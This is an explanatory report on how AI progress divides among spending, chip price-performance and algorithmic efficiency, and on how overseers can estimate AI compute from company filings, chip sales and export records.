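# Spending-Driven and Efficiency-Driven AI Progress: Which Can Be Observed and Governed

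## The three drivers of AI progress and how to divide progress among them

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has three main drivers: developers spend more on computing each year, chips deliver more computation per dollar, and researchers find better algorithms and data that get more capability out of the same amount of computation. All three go into every new model, so nobody can tell just by using an improved chatbot how much each driver contributed. Analysts can instead estimate how fast each driver grows and divide total progress in proportion to those growth rates. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the rates.

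### How developers train a model

The models discussed here are general-purpose ones, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and it happens in two stages.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains the network on enormous quantities of text and other material. With text, the task is to predict what comes next, and after each mistake the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with guidance from more than 100 experts. The usual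 measure of the result is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The developer gives the model tasks and rewards good answers, as judged by people's preferences or by an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Much of what customers pay for comes from this stage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful assistant among the things models learn through RL. It also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

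Both stages consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, including RL, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. A run that size would take about 3,200 years on one chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would take less than two weeks on a hundred thousand such chips at full speed, though in practice chips run well below full speed.

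### Final runs, research and customers

Training compute covers only the run that produces the finished model. Developers also use their chips for research and inference. Research compute goes to doing trial runs, testing new methods and generating artificial training data, while inference means running finished models for users.

The final run is a smaller part of the whole than newcomers tend to expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 computing at roughly half research and development (R&D, which includes final runs) and half inference, with more going to R&D the year before. For three other companies Epoch AI has figures in dollars:

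| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, come from their share-listing documents. Those for Anthropic come from press reports and are less reliable, but they agree with its later filing for a share listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports from that filing that the company's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it going to customers by the company's own estimate. Epoch AI finds that final training runs take a minority of R&D computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, despite large differences in size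 and business model.

The phrase "spending on AI" is ambiguous. A company can double its computing bill by serving more customers or running more experiments, without training a larger model. Outsiders seldom see how a company divides its computing among these uses. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report this compute allocation, which is one of three measurements in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

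### From dollars to capability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes the path from money to a better model as two conversions. Hardware price-performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into performance. Either can improve on its own, which lowers the cost of a given result. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that correctly labelled 93% of the pictures in a standard photograph collection, and by 2021 it cost $5. That drop reflects both cheaper computation and better methods. Between 2012 and 2019, better methods also cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early and famous image classifier, by 97.7%, a figure that doesn't depend on chip prices.

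Effective compute puts the pieces into one number:

effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the dollar cost of chip time for the final run. Price-performance is measured in FLOP per dollar, so multiplying the two gives training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier set to 1 on a reference date, and it reaches 6 when researchers can get the same capability with a sixth of the computation. In an invented example, a developer spends $200 million at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have become six times as efficient since the reference date, effective compute is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer still using the old methods would need that many actual operations to build an equally good model, which would cost $1.2 billion at the same prices.

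Data has no separate term here, although the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists it as one of three inputs, alongside compute and algorithms. According to the report, training compute has grown about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly 2x to 6x a year, and training datasets have grown 2.5x a year. Multiplying the three rates would count data growth twice. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the amount of data that passes through it, so the 5x already includes the 2.5x (the remaining 2x would be larger networks). Improvements in data quality count as algorithmic efficiency, though the name doesn't suggest it, because a model learns more per operation when its developer filters out junk or writes artificial examples aimed at particular skills.

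### Growth rates multiply, so shares come from logarithms

Effective compute grows each year by the product of the growth factors for spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. If each driver's share is measured by how much growth would be lost without it, the shares can add up to more than 100%. Suppose training compute grows 5x and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. Without the better algorithms, growth would have been 5x, so they seem to account for ten of the fifteen, or 67%. Without the extra training compute, growth would have been 3x, so it seems to account for twelve of the fifteen, or 80%. The two shares add up to 147%.

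Logarithms remove the double counting, because they turn a product into a sum:

share of a driver = log(its growth factor) ÷ log(total growth factor)

One way to picture this is in doublings. Growth of 15x is 3.9 doublings, and each driver gets credit for the doublings it supplies.

For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 1.3x a year for hardware price-performance and 3x for algorithms. Dividing 5 by 1.3 leaves growth of about 3.85x a year for spending. Measured in doublings per year, spending contributes 1.94, hardware 0.38 and algorithms 1.58, for a total of 3.91. The shares are about 50%, 10% and 41%, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

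Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Using 6x instead of 3x for algorithmic progress raises the algorithms' share to 53%, with spending at 40% and hardware at 8%. At 10x, the algorithms' share is 59%. The table repeats the calculation with a newer figure for hardware price-performance, 1.49x a year since 2023, which leaves about 3.36x for spending.

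| Price-performance, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Spending (and longer runs) | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3x | 15x | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| 1.3x | 6x | 30x | 40% | 8% | 53% |
| 1.3x | 10x | 50x | 34% | 7% | 59% |
| 1.49x | 3x | 15x | 45% | 15% | 41% |
| 1.49x | 6x | 30x | 36% | 12% | 53% |
| 1.49x | 10x | 50x | 31% | 10% | 59% |

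The last column is the same in both halves of the table because correcting the chip figure only moves credit between hardware and spending, whose product stays at 5x. The algorithms' share depends on the algorithmic rate and the growth of training compute, and it exceeds one half when the algorithmic rate is above 5x. Published estimates of that rate fall on both sides of 5x. Whether AI progress is "mostly compute" or "mostly algorithms" therefore depends on a rate that nobody knows to within a factor of two.

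A share of this kind is a share of growth in effective compute. It is also a share of growth in capability only if each doubling of effective compute adds about the same amount of capability, which is a common and convenient working assumption.

### How firm the inputs are

Growth in training compute is the best documented of the inputs, but it is still an estimate because the leading companies rarely publish how much compute a given model used. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found growth of about 4x a year since 2018 for the largest models of all kinds, and about 5x for the largest language models after mid-2020. Using 4x instead of 5x in the example, with algorithmic progress at 3x, would raise the algorithms' share only from 41% to 44%. A change in the trend itself would matter more. Citing Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that most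 of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL. The largest runs had probably passed that mark by 2025. A reply pointed out that "most" does not rule out higher figures for the strongest models, so the 5x trend may still hold for them, though it plainly does not describe every model near the frontier.

Mistakes in the growth rate also compound. The *International AI Safety Report* projects that training compute will grow 125-fold by 2030 in one passage and roughly 3,000-fold in another. At 5x a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five.

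Epoch AI estimated that the price-performance of AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them, then fitted a trend. The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. In the example with 3x algorithms, hardware's share is 2% if price-performance grows 6% a year, and 24% if it grows 91%, the improvement of chips bought in 2025 over those bought in 2024. This alone can make a split for a single year badly wrong, and chips delivered in one year may not train a model until the next. The figures also rely on peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications and on estimated prices, which for Google's and Amazon's own chips are close to procurement cost.

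Spending growth is calculated as the residual, so it inherits the errors in the other two estimates, but it can be checked against a direct estimate. *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of training runs is growing 3.5x a year, which falls between the two residuals of 3.36x and 3.85x. Estimates of company-wide compute spending show similar growth. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at 3x. Those totals include the compute used for customers and research, so they are weaker evidence about training runs.

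The label "spending (and longer runs)" mentions longer runs because a developer can enlarge a run by using the same chips for more months. That costs money, because the chips could have been doing something else, but it involves no new purchase. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Dividing 3.85x by 1.4x leaves about 2.75x for growth in the value of the hardware in use, which is the part outsiders might be able to see by watching chip sales. The same analysis puts the economic limit on run length at about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027. After that, developers would have to buy or rent more chips to keep up the pace.

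Epoch AI has applied the logarithmic method to training compute alone, with different parts: chip speed, number of chips and training time. These grew 1.41x, 1.69x and 1.53x a year, for shares of about 27%, 41% and 33%. Hardware price-performance, which improved 1.3x a year, would account for only about 20% of the same growth, because faster chips also cost more and the extra price counts as spending.

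Algorithmic efficiency is by far the least certain of the three drivers. Nobody observes it directly. Analysts infer it by comparing models of different dates, so their estimates include whatever they fail to measure elsewhere. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Across that interval, the formula gives algorithms between 30% and 71% of progress. The total is also open to dispute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the same three drivers and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year. If training compute grows 5x a year, that leaves only 2x for algorithms.

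### Why an overseer needs the split

Spending and chips can be observed. Companies report what they spend on data centres, chip makers report what they sell, and a large training site draws as much electricity as a city and takes about two years to build. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips because few firms make them and the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A better training method, by contrast, may exist only as a few hundred lines of code and the knowledge of several people. Its owner can use it in the next run without buying anything, and a rival can copy it after one conversation. Scher and Thiergart call algorithmic progress one of the core difficulties in verifying any agreement to limit AI. An overseer who can track spending and hardware but not algorithms sees about 60% of the growth if algorithms improve 3x a year, and about 40% if they improve 10x.

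The split also determines how quickly a capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability each year, from a performance effect, where the same budget buys a better model. Both come from gains in price-performance and algorithmic efficiency and require no increase in spending. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. If price-performance grows 1.3x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, an equally capable model would cost about $128 million a year later and $33 million the year after. At 1.49x and 6x, the figures are $56 million and $6 million. Algorithmic progress alone reduces the compute a given capability needs, so rules that apply only above a fixed quantity of training compute become less effective at the algorithmic rate. backslashN saw the low Claude figures as bad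 news for any agreement that depends on counting computation.

The leaders keep their advantage in this picture because the same improvements also apply to their larger budgets. The few companies that spend the most will therefore usually reach a new capability first, which gives an overseer some notice before others reach it. The length of that notice again depends on the rates.

### Gains from RL, and efficiency that spending bought

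Two things complicate the identity. The first is RL. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency describe pretraining, because companies publish very little about how much compute they use for RL. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from RL and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which training compute does not include. The first "reasoning" models, which RL teaches to work through a problem in steps, appeared in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. Part of that gain came from extra compute during RL, which the identity would count as spending, and part came from new methods, which it would count as algorithms. Without figures for RL compute, outside analysts cannot separate the two and tend to attribute both to algorithms.

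The second is that money buys some of the efficiency. It pays for the chips on which researchers run experiments to discover and test better methods. It may also buy efficiency by paying for a larger final run, because some improvements help a large model far more than a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, in logarithms, to such scale-dependent changes. Taken literally, the identity implies that if governments froze training compute, effective compute would keep growing 3x a year from algorithms alone. But if most of the 3x came from running known methods at ever larger scale, a freeze would stop much of that growth too, and the 41% in the first row of the table would overstate how much progress an overseer can't control.

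## Estimating AI spending from company accounts

Spending is the best documented of the three drivers. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, and a company about to list its shares publishes a lot of information at once. Outsiders can use these documents to estimate what the industry spends on computing and who pays whom. The documents are much less useful for estimating the cost of one final training run, which is the figure used in the effective-compute formula.

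### Capital expenditure and how companies pay for it

In the United States, companies report their spending in quarterly (Form 10-Q) and annual (Form 10-K) filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The first figure to look at is capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. It appears in the cash flow statement under investing activities, usually as purchases of property and equipment. Epoch AI adds up this figure for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, which together owned 71% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025.

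*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the combined spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) lists $44.2 billion for Amazon, $35.7 billion for Alphabet and $30.9 billion for Microsoft, which leaves about $45 billion for Meta and Oracle. Newer quarterly reports have since come out and would be a better starting point for a new estimate.

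Multiplying that quarter by four gives $624 billion for the year, which is too low because spending keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth at a fairly steady 70% a year, or about 14% a quarter. At that rate the four quarters add up to $770 billion, which matches the projection in *The Epoch Brief*. Fiscal quarters can also differ from calendar quarters, as with Microsoft, whose third quarter runs from January to March. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* adds a quarter only when all five companies have reported, so that missing reports don't look like a fall in spending.

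The companies increasingly borrow to pay for this. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that the five companies' capital expenditure would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in the year, about two-fifths of their projected capital expenditure. The Bank's Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread. The circularity also makes spending harder to add up, because when a supplier lends a customer the money to buy the supplier's chips, one purchase can appear as a loan, a sale and an investment.

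Companies list their leases and purchase commitments in the notes to their accounts, showing what they have promised to pay and roughly when. Cloud providers report their side of these contracts as backlog, meaning signed business they have yet to deliver. Google Cloud's backlog had passed $460 billion by early 2026.

### What Anthropic's listing documents add

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended several times in November, is the one to consult for a developer's compute costs.

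Capital expenditure captures very little of the AI spending of a company that rents its chips, as Anthropic does. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports capital expenditure of $482 million for the first half of 2026, when the compute bill was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) attributes $5.6 billion of that bill to the second quarter, and *The finances of AI* puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion.

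That is a rise of almost 80% in three months, but the amount of compute Anthropic used probably grew less. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, that compute would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term prices, the whole bill would have been about $8.3 billion, and the rise would have been 49%. Spending also depends on market prices, and Epoch AI found that the hourly price of rented chips had risen by about 30% during 2026 by May.

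The commitments are much larger than the bills, and harder to add up. The October version left the total blank, so readers summed the contracts themselves. They counted different sets of contracts, so Forlini got $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully got $630 billion from seven contracts, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, got roughly $800 billion. The total was $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, the company expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest comes between 2031 and 2045. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, that averages about $117 billion a year, nearly three times the annualised bill for the third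 quarter of 2026.

AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the 2 November total, or 24%, relates to contracts that have termination rights or depend on conditions. For example, inter.capital reports that a contract with SpaceX, which owns large data centres in Memphis, was worth up to $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side could exit with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment was nearer $4 billion. SpaceX disclosed these terms in its own S-1 in May, five months before Anthropic's became public, so suppliers' filings are worth reading as well as the customer's.

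### From capital expenditure to final training runs

To estimate how much of the $156.1 billion went into hardware for OpenAI's final training runs, an overseer would multiply it by a series of shares, each of which has a range of possible values.

The first step removes non-AI assets. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) puts the AI share at roughly 75%. The second step removes buildings, cooling and power equipment. *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, while Tully puts chips and related gear at around 80% of a data centre's cost, so 70% is a fair middle value.

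Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled that year while the world's tripled, so its share of the new chips was about an eighth higher, at 11% to 17%. Applying this share to the five companies assumes that OpenAI uses the same proportion of their chips as of the world's, which is only roughly true.

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D. For the last step, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The table uses 12%. The ranges for the AI share and the R&D share are judgements.

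| Step | Share kept | Range | Amount left | If every guess is low or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capital expenditure | | | $156.1 billion | |
| AI assets | 75% | 65–85% | $117 billion | $101–133 billion |
| Servers only | 70% | 60–80% | $82 billion | $61–106 billion |
| OpenAI's share | 14% | 11–17% | $11.5 billion | $6.7–18 billion |
| R&D | 50% | 40–65% | $5.7 billion | $2.7–11.7 billion |
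| Final runs | 12% | 6–23% | $0.7 billion | $0.16–2.7 billion |

The last column ends with a 17-fold range, but the true figure would be at either end only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Adding the squares of their logarithms, the usual way to combine multiplied errors, then gives a range of about $0.3 billion to $1.4 billion. The final-run share contributes three-quarters of the remaining variance, so better data on buildings or cloud contracts would hardly narrow the range.

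The $0.7 billion result is also the purchase price of the servers, not the cost of a run, because the servers will work for years and OpenAI rents them.

Starting from a developer's own compute bill avoids that problem and skips the first three steps. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion. If serving customers accounted for a third of that, the upper limit for the first half of the year, about $6.7 billion went to R&D. If final training runs took 12% of R&D spending, they came to $0.8 billion for the quarter, and a share of 6% to 23% gives $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion. The estimate varies nearly fourfold even though the bill is known almost exactly. Narrowing the range would require the company's internal figures on how it allocates compute.

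### How firm the final-run share is

Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending for MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents and matched it to models released one quarter later, since the money goes out before the model does. They then priced each model's training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. If each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million.

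The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which is where the range in the table comes from. The sample is small, with only three companies, and the OpenAI figure dates from 2024. The shares also measure dollars rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the money.

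Converting cloud spending into a number of chips works better. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) fits a growth curve to both totals and estimates that Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip, a common unit of comparison, and 8,760 hours in a year, that would rent about 209,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. For OpenAI, Epoch AI could compare the estimate from spending with one based on the electrical capacity the company had disclosed. The two were close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million chips from spending and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending was 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from power.

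### Where the accounts mislead

Adding Amazon's capital expenditure to Anthropic's compute bill counts some servers twice, because Amazon's figure includes chips that Anthropic rents. Double counting is a risk when a developer's compute bill is much larger than its own assets. Counting either owners' or users' spending, but not both, avoids the problem. Even then, companies account differently for sales through cloud providers. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's equivalent sales and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI thinks the choice of accounting treatment could change its estimates by 10% to 25%.

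**Leases and joint vehicles can sit outside the main accounts.** Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of about $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Institutional investors lend the money up front, and suppliers such as Broadcom, which helps make the chips, take on part of the risk. Epoch AI concluded from these arrangements that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a related arrangement, found in the exhibits to the filing, in which $42 billion of Broadcom notes pay Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, and the interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash. Estimates based only on cash payments will miss such rent. It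 tends to appear as lease commitments in the notes to the accounts that are far larger than the lease debts on the balance sheet, or as guarantees in a supplier's accounts.

**Private and Chinese companies disclose little.** OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts became public through a journalist, not a filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's costs at $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft. In China, the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai are exceptions, and Z.ai's R&D compute figure covers fees to outside providers but not its own hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares Chinese and American laboratories mainly by training compute because there is too little data on their total budgets. If the final training runs of a company's published models would have cost half or more of its reported R&D compute spending, its accounts may well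 leave out some of its computing. The company may instead have learned from rivals and needed fewer experiments, which Denain and Wu considered as a reason for MiniMax's higher final-run share.

Company accounts are already out of date when they are published. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026, and the public version came out 147 days later with accounts that ended on 30 June. Its third-quarter figures came out 33 days after the quarter ended. If a company's compute spending grows 4x a year, a figure one quarter old is about 30% below the current rate. Chips also take time to install, which adds a further delay. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. An analyst can correct for the delay by comparing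 the end date of the accounts with the date being estimated and carrying the trend forward.

**Total spending does not show the size of a single run.** The $0.8 billion estimated for Anthropic's final runs in one quarter could have paid for one very large run or eight runs of $100 million each. Model releases help distinguish these cases. With the formula above, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million, or 2% of the third-quarter bill, and by Kaplan's account most Claude models of 2026 stayed below that size. When a company's bill grows 4x a year and most of its models stay below the same size, the extra money is mainly going into experiments and serving customers.

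### Seeing plans before the capacity exists

The same documents are unusually useful for forecasting total spending. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. Outsiders can read the resulting commitments. Forlini found contracts worth $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Large companies also publish spending plans for the year. Meta, for example, raised its 2026 range to between $125 billion and $145 billion.

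Spending plans can be converted into rough estimates of data-centre capacity. *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so the $117 billion of AI spending in the first quarter of 2026 would pay for about three gigawatts, much of it still to be built.

Short-range forecasts from company accounts have been accurate. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, which was within 1% of the result. Full-year forecasts have shifted much more. Forecasts for 2026 rose from over $600 billion in December 2025 (IEEE ComSoc) to nearly $700 billion in April (Axios' *AI's compute wars*, 2026) and $770 billion by June (Epoch AI).

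Commitments can overstate or understate future spending. Anthropic could cancel some of its contracts, and Amodei has said that it plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can meet its obligations if demand is weak. It also rents more at short notice when demand is strong, as it did with the $5.0 billion in the third quarter. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about 1.8 times the annualised third-quarter bill, before any such additions.

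## Counting AI chips through sales and export records

Company accounts show how much money a company spent. To convert that into computing operations, an analyst has to know which chips the money bought, and sales and trade records show this fairly well.

### Why outsiders can count chips

Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and, in China, Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The four American designers depend on a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. It makes their processors on its most advanced production lines, then mounts each one beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of that memory.

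Each of these stages limits how many chips companies can make. As a hypothetical example, if TSMC handled 10,000 packaging wafers a month for one designer and each wafer yielded 15 finished chips, the designer couldn't sell many more than 150,000 chips a month for long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the wafers, packaging and memory that the leading designers use, so an analyst can check a count from sales against factory output.

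Customs officers also record chips that cross borders, using international product codes. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, and code 847180, for servers and related machines. In 2023, countries imported $304 billion of goods under the first code and $35 billion under the second, but AI chips make up only part of either total. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) explains that trade data classify the product that crosses the border and ignore the parts inside it. An Nvidia chip therefore counts as a circuit when shipped alone and as a computer when shipped inside a finished server. An analyst who follows only one code will lose track of chips in any country that assembles servers.

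Counting chips has another advantage over looking for data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so an overseer could find every large data centre and still miss the run.

### From revenue to operations

Estimates usually start with the chip designer's revenue. Nvidia reports its AI revenue every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price to get the number of chips sold.

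Chips of different generations vary too much in performance to be counted one for one, so Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

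Suppose a designer earns $50 billion from AI chips in a quarter (the figures are again invented). If $40 billion came from a new model that costs $40,000 and runs 2.3 times as fast as an H100, and $10 billion came from H100s at $25,000, the designer sold a million new chips and 400,000 old ones, or 2.7 million H100e. If the true split was $30 billion and $20 billion, the total is 2.5 million, only 6% less. Errors in price matter more. If every assumed price is 20% too high, the count comes out 17% too low.

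Adding up the quarters gives the stock, which converts to operations with the peak speed used earlier:

operations per year = H100e × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × utilisation × 31.5 million seconds

At 25% utilisation, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, enough for about 1,600 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The size of the stock and who holds it

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was 3.3x a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Total capacity grew 2.6x over the latest year that Epoch AI measured. If it grows at the same rate in 2026, it will reach around 50 million H100e by the end of the year.

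Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 1.5x in either direction from the central figure. If the total is equally uncertain, the stock at the end of 2025 was between 13 million and 30 million. Because the stock grows 2.5x a year, an error of 1.5x equals about five months of growth. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable, because it discloses the most, and those for Amazon's chips are the least reliable.

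Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's chips by number. China's 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute imply that its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

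*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogues large installations instead of chips, found that the United States had about 75% of their computing performance and China 15%. The Chinese figures in such catalogues are probably too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treat them as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated among companies. The five biggest American cloud companies increased their share from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes around half of Nvidia's flagship revenue to these five, then divides it among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital expenditure, so a mistake in reading the accounts carries over into the chip counts behind these shares.

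### Export controls and what licences reveal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules often. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the Commerce Department required a licence in April 2025. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July, and China then restricted imports itself. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, began reviewing licence applications for a stronger class of chip, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Until then it had in effect presumed it would refuse them.

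The newest export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the rule's main purpose as closing the loophole through which Chinese developers rented American chips in data centres outside China. Sellers and data centres must now investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licences.

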